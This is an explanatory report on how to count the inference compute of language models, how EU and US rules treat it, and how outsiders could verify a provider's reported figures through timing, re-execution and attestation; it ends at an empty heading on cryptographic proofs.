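When memory traffic limits speed, the chip time per token depends on how many requests share each read of the weights, even though the FLOPs per token stay the same. Epoch AI's formula for short contexts gives Llama 3.1 70B a chip time of 42 milliseconds per token at the H100's rated speeds if one request runs alone and 0.14 milliseconds if about 300 run together.

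Agents show the same effect. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, each turn added on average 1.5 to 7.3 times as many new input tokens as output tokens. Both kinds of token need about the same number of FLOPs at a given position, so prefill probably accounted for more than half of the arithmetic. But decoding took 91.0 to 98.6% of the model's running time as long as earlier tokens stayed in the cache.

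Operators can narrow this gap with chunked prefill, which processes parts of new inputs while decoding waits for memory. The two phases then share chip time, so it's hard to divide a bill for chip-hours between them.

Energy use doesn't follow the operation count either. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves the number of multiplications and additions unchanged, but in measurements compiled in *Position* for models with about 65 billion parameters, it lowered the energy per token from about 3.5 to 1.2 joules. The size of the saving is uncertain because the measurements come from different systems.

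### Serving cost at different context lengths

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters. Each request has 1,000 output tokens. The last column adds the input tokens.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
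|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Chip time per output token is 40 times as high with the longest inputs as with the shortest, mostly because each output token comes with 16 times as many input tokens. Chip time per token, counting both input and output, rises only 2.8-fold.

Epoch AI calculated these figures, but fitted the calculation to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. For the shortest requests, these lower speeds reduced the estimate for a rack of 72 GB200 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. The calculation assumes that the chips process every input token, so the last row probably understates what they could produce for agents with working caches.

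Measurements from real sessions show a smaller effect on decoding. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's median decoding speed fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 input tokens to 55 at 185,000, so the time per token rose by about a third while the context grew 15-fold. Claude's overall speed, which includes the wait for the first token, stayed almost flat up to much longer contexts. Speeds varied widely at every length. Scheduling and model version changes may explain part of the trend.

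Costs also differ between models at similar lengths. Based on vLLM's figures for the *AgentX* sessions, a million tokens, nearly all of them cached, cost about 0.8 cents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.4 cents on Kimi K3, or about seven times as much. Both models ran on GB300 chips and generated more than 50 tokens per second for most users. At position 142,000, the median input length of those sessions, the formula gives K3 about 6.5 times as many FLOPs per token as V4-Pro. The two ratios may be close partly by chance, because memory traffic, the number of chips and software also affect the cost.

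### Which differences a mean-span estimate can include

The formula remains correct if one applies it to every token that the service processes, at the token's true position. For a request to a dense model with $P$ cached tokens and $q$ processed ones, input and output together, this gives

$$C \approx 2Nq + 4Lwq\left(P + \frac{q}{2}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the mean attention span. At the medians from Zhu and colleagues, where $P$ is 119,000 and $q$ is 1,089, Llama 3.1 70B would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. If the cache were lost, the same request would need 72 times as many.

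Logs of how many tokens each request reused, processed and generated are enough to account for request lengths, cache hits and repeated prefill, without measurements on the chips. Averages across requests are not enough, because compute also depends on where the processed tokens fall in the text. Suppose one input of 100,000 tokens is entirely cached and another of the same length is not cached at all. Treating both as half cached gives the right number of processed tokens but places all of them in the second half of the text, which overestimates the FLOPs by 24%.

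A service that logs how many tokens it drafts can count the rejected ones in the same sum, as extra processed tokens. Discarded entries and duplicated selectors raise the effective span or the compute per entry, but by how much depends on the software and on how the model is split across chips. The provider has to measure the increase by profiling or with operation counters, which are also the only way to detect unexpected padding.

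Such corrections can quickly become outdated. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers made to serving software in the first months of *AgentX*, many of them to caching and to how chips divide the work.

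## What do compute reporting rules ask about inference?

Most rules on AI compute apply to training. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act has no threshold for inference compute, but the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models has an entry for it. The instructions let the provider decide most of what determines the figure.

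### The EU's documentation form

The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to document its models in another adequate way. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

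Five entries on the form relate to inference compute. The AI Office is the Commission's enforcement body. Downstream providers are companies that build the model into their own products.

| Entry | Required detail | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum input size | One figure per type of input, such as text or images | AI Office, downstream providers |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures, or a range | AI Office (figure); national authorities and downstream providers (range) |
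| Architecture | A general description, about 20 words | All three |
| "Benchmarked amount of computation used for inference" | FLOPs, to two significant figures | AI Office, national authorities |
| Method for the inference figure | A computational task and the hardware | AI Office, national authorities |

Authorities receive the entries meant for them only if the AI Office requests those entries for a stated legal purpose, and they must keep them confidential. Customers and outside researchers will therefore not see the inference figure unless the provider publishes it.

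The maximum input size can be somewhat smaller than the maximum context window, because the window also has to hold the output. The maximum input size doesn't show how much compute the model uses. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have windows of one million tokens, but a token at the end of that window takes about 12 times as many FLOPs in K3 as in K3.1 Pro. An official would need the active parameters, attention spans and attention widths to calculate this difference, but the form has no specific entries for them.

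A footnote in the form links the inference entry to energy use. The Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, which the experts who drafted the Code take to include inference. Because inference energy depends on more than the model, the entry is limited to information "depending only on the model, namely computational resources used for inference".

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, inference compute depends on the length of the requests, the use of caching and the serving software, as well as on the model. Second, FLOPs are a poor guide to energy, as the earlier comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit weights showed.

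### Five ways to generate 100,000 tokens

The form gives "generating 100000 tokens" as an example task and 64 Nvidia A100 chips as example hardware. The next table applies that task to Llama 3.1 70B, the dense model from the earlier calculations. The model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each in every row except the second.

| Task | FLOPs | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests with very short prompts | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
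| One request with a very short prompt and 100,000 tokens of output | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 |
| 100 requests, each after a 127,000-token prompt that is already cached | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |
| 100 requests that share one 127,000-token prompt, which the model processes once | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ | 6.1 |
| 100 requests, each after a different, uncached 127,000-token prompt | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 280 |

All five fit the description "generating 100,000 tokens". In the last row, the prompts account for 99% of the FLOPs. A provider could argue that the task covers only generation and leave out the prompt FLOPs, which would reduce the figure to that of the third row.

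The sample result on the form is 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, though this figure may not be for the sample task. If it is, a model like Llama 3.1 70B would have to read an uncached prompt of about 28,000 tokens before each answer to use that much compute.

The choice of task can also change which of two models needs more compute. For the 100 short requests, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 0.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 42% fewer than Llama 3.1 70B. With 127,000 cached tokens before each answer, it needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁷, more than four times as many as Llama, because its attention takes more FLOPs per past token. A provider that wants to report a low figure could choose short requests.

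Naming the hardware does little to settle any of this, because the formula gives the same result for 64 A100s as for one H100. The number of operations the chips perform can also vary with how the software divides the model among them. A description of the hardware alone wouldn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was running the same selector on eight chips at once.

### The missing measurement method

Providers choose their own task because the Commission has not prescribed one. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission set measurement methods in a delegated act (secondary legislation) so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. The form's instructions for the inference entry apply "in the absence of" such an act.

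Officials have discussed setting out a methodology in a delegated act since at least November 2024. Euronews (2024) quoted Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Commission, as saying, "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act." But in early 2026 an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" items of secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether this ruled out adoption in 2026.

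The Commission nevertheless kept working on measurement. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports a consultation that ran until May 15. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers both training and inference and should inform a measurement framework and perhaps an energy label. The Commission wants data on computational resources, electricity and hardware, which could support a better measure of energy than FLOPs alone. A common method for the inference entry would still have to specify input lengths and caching.

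### The industry objection

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) already included the inference entry. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing it. Its legal argument is that the Act concerns only the compute used to develop a model. The paper also lists inference compute among several entries that touch on trade secrets "without clear value for regulatory outcomes".

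The legal argument was plausible. Even *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), which supports reporting on inference, described inference energy as previously unaddressed and proposed a specific interpretation of the Act to bring it into scope. The Code's drafters kept the entry and added the footnote, which bases the entry on the Act's requirement to document energy instead of the one on training compute. This answers the legal objection if "energy consumption of the model" includes the energy used to run it, which only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle authoritatively.

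The concern about trade secrets has some basis too. Dividing the figure for 100 short requests by 200,000 (two FLOPs per parameter for each of 100,000 tokens) gives about 71 billion, the number of active parameters in Llama 3.1 70B. For a closed mixture-of-experts model, that number may be secret, and the form doesn't otherwise require it. A second figure for long prompts would also reveal roughly how much compute the model uses for attention. But the figure goes only to authorities with a duty of confidentiality, and the AI Office can already request the total number of parameters.

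On architecture, the final form is closer to the industry paper's position. The draft required a detailed description of how a systemic-risk model's architecture departs from standard designs. The final form requires only general descriptions and leaves the additional documentation for such models to a separate chapter of the Code. A detailed description would have made the inference figure much easier to interpret.

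### How the Commission counts training compute

The European Commission has published far more detailed instructions for training compute than for inference compute. An annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 18, 2025) offers two ways to estimate training compute. The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

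The hardware-based approach estimates compute from chip-hours, using the formula given earlier. For a language model that used 370,000 H100 chip-hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large dense Transformers, the Commission simplifies this to

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

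where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Two of the six FLOPs are those of an ordinary forward pass, as in inference. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

Providers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but they must document their assumptions. No comparable requirements apply to the inference entry, where the choice of task alone can change the result by a factor of 280.

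The hardware-based approach is also harder to apply to inference. Language-model training typically achieves 20 to 60% of a chip's peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission. A provider that assumes 50% is therefore unlikely to be off by more than a factor of 2.5. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 70B generating a single token at the end of its window, the chip achieved less than 1% of its peak speed.

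### Counting every precision equally

Under the guidelines, each operation counts once, whether its numbers have 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek's "equivalent FP8 FLOPs" would not be a valid count because they give less weight to low-precision operations.

Erben and colleagues explain that counting operations equally, whatever their precision, suits a threshold that stands in for capability. A model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers, although its training can take twice as long. The number of operations is therefore a better indicator of capability than the time they take. Precision still matters in the hardware-based approach, because the provider has to use the peak speed for the right number format.

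But the inference entry is meant to indicate energy use, and low-precision operations generally use less energy, so counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, discards useful information. The form doesn't specify how to count low-precision operations. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, equal counting would roughly double the apparent growth in compute per token at long contexts, compared with DeepSeek's own weighting.

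Erben and colleagues mix the two purposes in one case. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, but for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, they suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. They get this figure by dividing 6 by about 38, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary operations to that used by BitNet operations, so it reflects energy use rather than the number of operations.

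### When inference counts as training

Some inference counts towards the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data (text or other material generated by an AI model) that is not publicly accessible, the forward passes that produced the data count towards the cumulative training compute. This includes passes for data that the provider later discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

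Context length can decide whether such a project crosses the threshold. Suppose a provider uses Llama 3.1 70B to generate a trillion tokens of training data in samples of 1,000 tokens. With very short prompts, this takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, just over 1% of the threshold. If the model first reads a new 127,000-token document for every sample, the same job takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, four times the threshold, before any training begins. An estimate based only on the number of generated tokens would leave out nearly all of this compute.

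Erben and colleagues would have preferred to exclude synthetic data generation from cumulative compute, because the data can be used in many training runs and generating it doesn't update a model's weights. But they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act explicitly includes it.

The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because providers may not be able to tell it apart from other public data. They also exclude model evaluations, failed experiments and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

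Several of these exclusions conflict with the proposal by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, to count everything a developer spends on developing a system, including multiplications by zero if the chip carries them out. Otherwise, they argue, developers can make a project look smaller by leaving out parts of it. Their main example is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the training of R1, one of V3's teachers.

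Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines because they counted teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train them. It counts a teacher's compute only for the passes that generate non-public data.

They also recommend itemised reports with a calculation and a justification for each activity, and accept reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable. They would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounts could burden developers and expose sensitive information.

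These principles cover development, not deployment, but the dispute over recomputation would also matter for inference. A rule that counts all operations performed would include the compute services use to reprocess text after losing a cache, while a rule modelled on the Commission's exclusion of recomputation might leave it out.

### Footnote 13

The formula $6PD$ leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with context. Footnote 13 of the guidelines therefore restricts the formula to "large" models, those with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This is supposed to ensure that the context-dependent compute is negligible.

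The condition resembles the one that Kaplan and colleagues derived, but theirs compares the context with the model's width instead of its number of parameters. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900. Llama 3.1 70B has over six million times that many parameters, so it easily meets the Commission's condition, but its width is 8,192, so it doesn't meet Kaplan's.

In practice, every language model would pass the Commission's test. Even with a context of one million tokens, the threshold would be only about 83,000 parameters. The smallest model in Kaplan's study has two layers, a width of 128 and roughly 390,000 parameters outside its lookup table. With a context of 1,024 tokens, it would need significantly more than 85 parameters to count as "large", yet attention adds two thirds to the compute its weights require.

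The mistake matters only when a provider trains on long texts. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, attention adds about 8% to $6PD$ if the training texts have 8,192 tokens. The addition exceeds the 30% margin once the texts reach about 32,000 tokens. If all the texts had 131,072 tokens, the true compute would be 2.2 times the estimate. A provider could then report 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for a training run that took 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

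The wording is probably a drafting error. The footnote refers readers to a source in "footnote 16", but the document has only 14 footnotes, and the reference to Kaplan and colleagues is in the last one. The Commission appears not to have published a corrected version, although it can amend the guidelines at any time. Providers remain responsible for an estimate within 30% even if they pass the test, so those who train on long texts should add the attention term.

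The same shortcut would be worse for inference. In the last row of the 100,000-token table, the model processes 12.8 million tokens, including the prompts. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, this gives 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than half the correct figure.

### Rules in the United States

US rules have likewise focused on developing models. Executive Order 14110, which the federal government has rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that neither the order nor California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took inference compute into account.

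California later enacted SB 53. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says the law relies on a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs and a revenue threshold. Ord mentions no duty to report inference compute. Casper and colleagues also list 2025 bills from New York and Michigan among proposals whose requirements depend on development cost or compute.

### Adding inference to the thresholds

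Criticism of training thresholds has grown as models rely more on longer reasoning. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) warns that these thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments had urged updating the 10²⁵ threshold, which tens of further models were about to exceed. The Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although the internal note described by LexisNexis listed a review of the threshold as a priority.

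Ord argues that a model below the threshold can match one above it by using more compute for each answer. He cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

Compounding that estimate over four tenfold increases gives the equivalent of about 80 to 10,000 times as much training, so Ord's thousandfold gain is possible but far from certain. Performance also often stops improving after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude. Pistillo and Villalobos are more cautious than Ord. They estimate that replacing three or four orders of magnitude of training compute would take five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute, and would work only for mathematics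 and coding. For most other abilities, they expect inference to replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute before the gains level off.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding excess inference compute to the training total. They start from the level that would be normal for a model trained with the best balance of parameters and data. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, they put this at about 10¹¹. If the developer uses 10¹⁵ instead, they treat the excess as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training, which brings the total to 10²⁶ and puts the model above the EU's threshold. (They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, but going from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ is four.)

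A more serious problem with the unit is that Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but 10¹¹ FLOPs is about what a model of this size needs for a single token. Llama 3.1 70B takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would be three orders of magnitude above the baseline. An uncached prompt of 127,000 tokens would bring the total to more than five orders above it. Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, and provides little information about the effect of reading a long document. A workable rule would have to separate compute for extra reasoning from compute for long inputs.

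They also name two difficulties. Extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so few developers may want to use it to avoid a threshold. And hundreds of models exceed 10²³ FLOPs of training compute, which would be a lot for regulators to monitor.

Ord considers a second, lower training threshold instead. The rules would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOPs of pre-training, and those above perhaps 10²⁴ that are later trained for long reasoning. This would avoid measuring the compute of individual requests, but Ord warns that it would blur the clear line that makes thresholds practical.

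Ord also suggests testing capabilities directly, with a large inference budget for each test. SB 53 would not allow this, but the AI Act would, because it lets the Commission designate models as posing systemic risk on grounds other than training compute. He doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon training thresholds, since models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning and will probably remain the most capable.

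### Declaring an inference budget

In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget that users can set for one call to a model, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. Providers would also have to log the full reasoning for high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding these requirements to the EU's Code as technical annexes. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training, well below the EU threshold.

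With a declared budget, evaluators would know how much reasoning to allow in their tests, which they can't learn from the training total or the form's inference figure. However, a budget in tokens would not determine the compute, because each token takes more compute when the context before it is longer. For Llama 3.1 70B, 32,000 tokens of reasoning take about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs after a very short prompt and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ after 95,000 cached tokens.

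A limit per call also doesn't limit an agent's total compute, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. Caparelli Piochi recognizes this problem and writes that aggregate inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is plausible for the total across all of a model's users, but not for a single task of ordinary size. Even without caching, the 50-turn session in the earlier example took 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about one six-millionth of R1's training compute.

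The proposal covers only services whose provider controls the infrastructure. Anyone who downloads an open model can set a different budget, so for open models Caparelli Piochi would have developers disclose the relevant information in the model card instead. A declaration also would not cover distillation, which can give a small model some of a stronger model's abilities without a long reasoning budget.

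## Can outsiders verify a reported figure?

How much outsiders can verify depends on their access. Customers can only send text through the public interface and observe the answer, the price and the response time. For an open model, anyone can also download the weights and a configuration file with the model's dimensions. Authorities can sometimes request confidential documents and logs, such as the entries on the EU's form, and inspectors in a data centre could observe the chips. Calculating the mean attention span requires knowing the architecture, and calculating the compute of a whole service also requires knowing the workload, which isn't in any published file.

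### What the public interface shows

A tester can find the maximum window by sending longer and longer inputs until the service returns an error. But a service may accept a text without processing all of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as dropping earlier turns of a conversation, deleting cache entries or sending some requests to a smaller model. If only a small share of requests is affected, a tester can't detect these shortcuts from the answers alone.

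Outsiders can detect crude truncation by asking a model about facts at the beginning of a long text. They can measure its effective context length through the same interface, but neither test measures compute.

Commercial services also return usage records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's record has separate counts for input tokens, output tokens, reasoning tokens, tokens written to the cache and tokens read from it. Customers can therefore work out how many tokens each of their requests reused and processed, but they can't turn these counts into FLOPs without knowing the architecture. They also can't check OpenAI's counts of reasoning tokens, because OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning.

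### Recomputing the figure for an open model

If a model's weights are published, an outsider can do the calculation in a few minutes. For example, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers, a model width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 3,072. Each layer has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of dimension 128, and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. The best first step is to check that these dimensions reproduce the stated number of parameters.

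| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | 1,024 × (2,048 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 2,048) | 6.29 million |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 3 × 1,024 × 3,072 | 9.44 million |
| All 28 layers | 28 × 15.73 million | 440.4 million |
| Vocabulary table | 151,936 × 1,024 | 155.6 million |
| Total | | 596.0 million |

Adding the small weights that rescale vectors between steps brings the total to 596,049,920 parameters, the same figure Song gives. The model reuses the vocabulary table as its output layer, so all of these parameters count towards compute, and the weights take 1.19 billion FLOPs per token.

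Every layer uses full attention, so the mean span equals the token's position. The attention width is 16 × 128, or 2,048, and each past token adds 4 × 28 × 2,048 = 229,376 FLOPs. Beyond about position 5,200, attention takes more compute than the weights. At the end of the model's native context of 32,768 tokens, one token takes 8.7 billion FLOPs, and attention accounts for 86% of them. The cache is then 3.8 GB, about three times the size of the weights.

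Here, the common shortcut of dividing the model width by the number of heads gives a head size of 64, half the actual size, and would halve the estimated attention FLOPs.

The configuration shows how much compute the model needs as designed, but a company that serves the model may run it differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that offered Kimi K2, an earlier open model from Moonshot AI, in which some services were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version in their use of tools. Customers can test for such differences by asking a service to always pick the most probable token and comparing its answers with those of their own copy of the model. This test can reveal a changed model, but not repeated prefill or duplicated selector work, which leave the answers the same.

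### Timing a closed model

For a closed model, an outsider could try to infer the architecture from response times. If the tester sends fresh text and asks for a single token of output, the delay should follow

$$T(n) = a + bn + cn^2,$$

where $a$ is a fixed delay, $bn$ is the time for the weights and $cn^2$ is the time for attention. Suppose the hidden model is Llama 3.1 70B on eight H100 chips at 70% of their peak speed, with a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds. The tester would measure 1.26 seconds for 32,000 tokens, 2.80 for 64,000 and 7.34 for 128,000.

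These three times determine the three unknowns. At 32,000 tokens, the weights take about 0.81 seconds and attention about 0.24. The two times would be equal at an input of about 107,000 tokens, close to the model's true value of 108,000. Therefore, under ideal conditions, the fit recovers the ratio of attention compute to weight compute.

Fitting response times against prompt length doesn't recover the compute behind either the linear or the squared term, because the tester doesn't know how many chips the service uses. A model with half as many layers would use half the FLOPs per token but produce practically the same times on half as many chips. The tester can't infer the attention span from the fit either. A hybrid model with full attention in a quarter of its layers has nearly the same squared term as a dense model if those layers are four times as wide.

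Real conditions also distort the ratio, as the following calculations for the same model show.

| What the tester doesn't know | Input length at which attention seems to equal the weights |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 107,000 tokens |
| Half of each input was already cached | 72,000 tokens |
| Other requests delayed the 64,000-token test by 0.3 seconds | more than 500,000 tokens |
| The service used 16 chips for the longest input | none, because attention seems to take negative time |

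A tester can avoid cache hits by using new text each time, and can keep the fastest of several runs. But server load varies, as Karvonen and colleagues note, and an outsider can't see whether long inputs go to different hardware. Timing output tokens would not solve the problem, because at long contexts their speed usually depends on memory traffic rather than computation. Response times can show that a provider's account is implausible, but many combinations of model, hardware and software fit the same measurements.

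### Ansari's ratings of what is feasible

Token logs are enough to calculate a service's compute if an authority knows the architecture, but the provider writes those logs.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, using research papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. The scale has four steps, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. Agreement beyond chance was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 if one-step differences get no credit. Neither value is precise, because only seven items were compared.

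| Method | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts per request | Currently deployable | All four companies provide them |
| Counts of cached and reasoning tokens | Currently deployable | All four companies provide them |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | Cloud companies have the hardware, but model interfaces don't offer attestation |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Requires research (5 to 10 years) | Proofs for the largest models cost far too much |
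| Power monitoring per request | Speculative | No company offers it |

"Currently deployable" means the technology is in commercial use, not that it would stop a dishonest provider. Ansari rated each method separately against developers, deployers (whoever runs the model as a service), users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of resources. Neither kind of token count is adequate against a dishonest deployer at any level. Attestation is adequate against a dishonest deployer with medium resources, but this rating assumes that companies will offer it through their model interfaces.

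No method is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods as inadequate and three (attestation, signed tool calls and limits on the number of requests) as partly effective. A state can run models on its own machines, which commercial logs and controls don't cover. It may also be able to compromise the keys that attestation relies on.

### Attestation

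Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of what was loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the fingerprint covers the weights, the verifier also learns which model was loaded, without seeing the weights.

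A valid attestation shows that a particular program ran on a genuine chip. If that program counts the tokens or operations it processes, the verifier has good reason to trust the count. Without a counter, attestation shows where an output came from but not how much compute the service used. The provider may have processed the same text several times, or run other jobs on chips that the attestation doesn't cover.

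Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it works only on certain Nvidia chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Relying on a chip maker is a serious limitation for agreements between rival states, which may not trust the same manufacturer. Within one country, trusting the chip maker may be more acceptable than trusting the provider's own logs.

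### Running a sample of requests again

A verifier with the weights can repeat some of the provider's work. The main difficulty is that repeated runs can differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the chip and on which requests the service processes together. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt on the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs, although the model always picked its most probable token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found differences in four of 20 repeated runs even with a fixed model and input.

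Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, handles this in four steps.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random choices in the sampling process.
2. The provider adds the resulting noise to the score of each candidate token and picks the highest total.
3. The verifier feeds the whole text, prompt and answer, through a trusted copy of the model in a single prefill and adds the same noise.
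4. At each position, the verifier measures by how much its preferred token beats the one the provider chose. It averages these margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold from trusted runs.

More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 output tokens, the method could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. It was less sensitive to small changes when the provider and the verifier used different chips, because results from honest providers then varied more. Software that fixes the order of additions can remove most of the variation, but only if both sides use the same hardware and programs.

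Another approach is to ask the provider for a fingerprint of the model's internal values. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that checking one such fingerprint, TOPLOC, still takes the model weights and a lot of GPU memory. The fingerprint also shows only that the text matches the internal values. A provider could generate the text with a model that needs less compute, then run the advertised model over it once. This could save chip time but hardly any FLOPs, because prefill and decoding take about the same number of FLOPs per token.

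Re-executing requests takes a lot of compute when contexts are long. The typical coding-agent request from the earlier example takes 72 times as many FLOPs without its cache, so re-running 1% of such requests from scratch would take 72% as much compute as serving all of them. Replaying whole sessions in order avoids most of the extra compute, because the verifier can build up its own cache.

A successful check is strong evidence about the output, but it doesn't show how many operations the provider ran. If the service lost its cache and processed the whole context again, the output would be practically the same.

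### Skipping attention without changing the answer

Output checks can also fail to detect skipped computation, and more can be skipped undetected as the context gets longer. Any check has to tolerate ordinary rounding differences, and leaving out earlier tokens with very small attention weights can change the result by no more than rounding does.

Song measured how much compute a provider could save this way on Qwen3-4B, using Newton's *Opticks* and Python's source code as long texts. A program with access to the true attention weights dropped the least important tokens for as long as the output stayed within half the permitted error. The last column shows the result if the verifier also sees one more number per head and token, which common attention software already computes.

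| Context length | Attention's share of compute | Savings that pass an output check | Savings with the extra number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 25% | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 | 57% | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 | 73% | 52–55% | 33–37% |

These are upper limits on skipping during decoding, because a real provider would have to predict which tokens don't matter before computing their weights. But sparse attention already makes such predictions with fairly little compute. At 32,768 tokens, a correct output could therefore have taken anywhere from perhaps half of the design compute to all of it. To find the mean attention span, a verifier needs to see the software or the chips as well as the output.

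### Cryptographic proofs of inference

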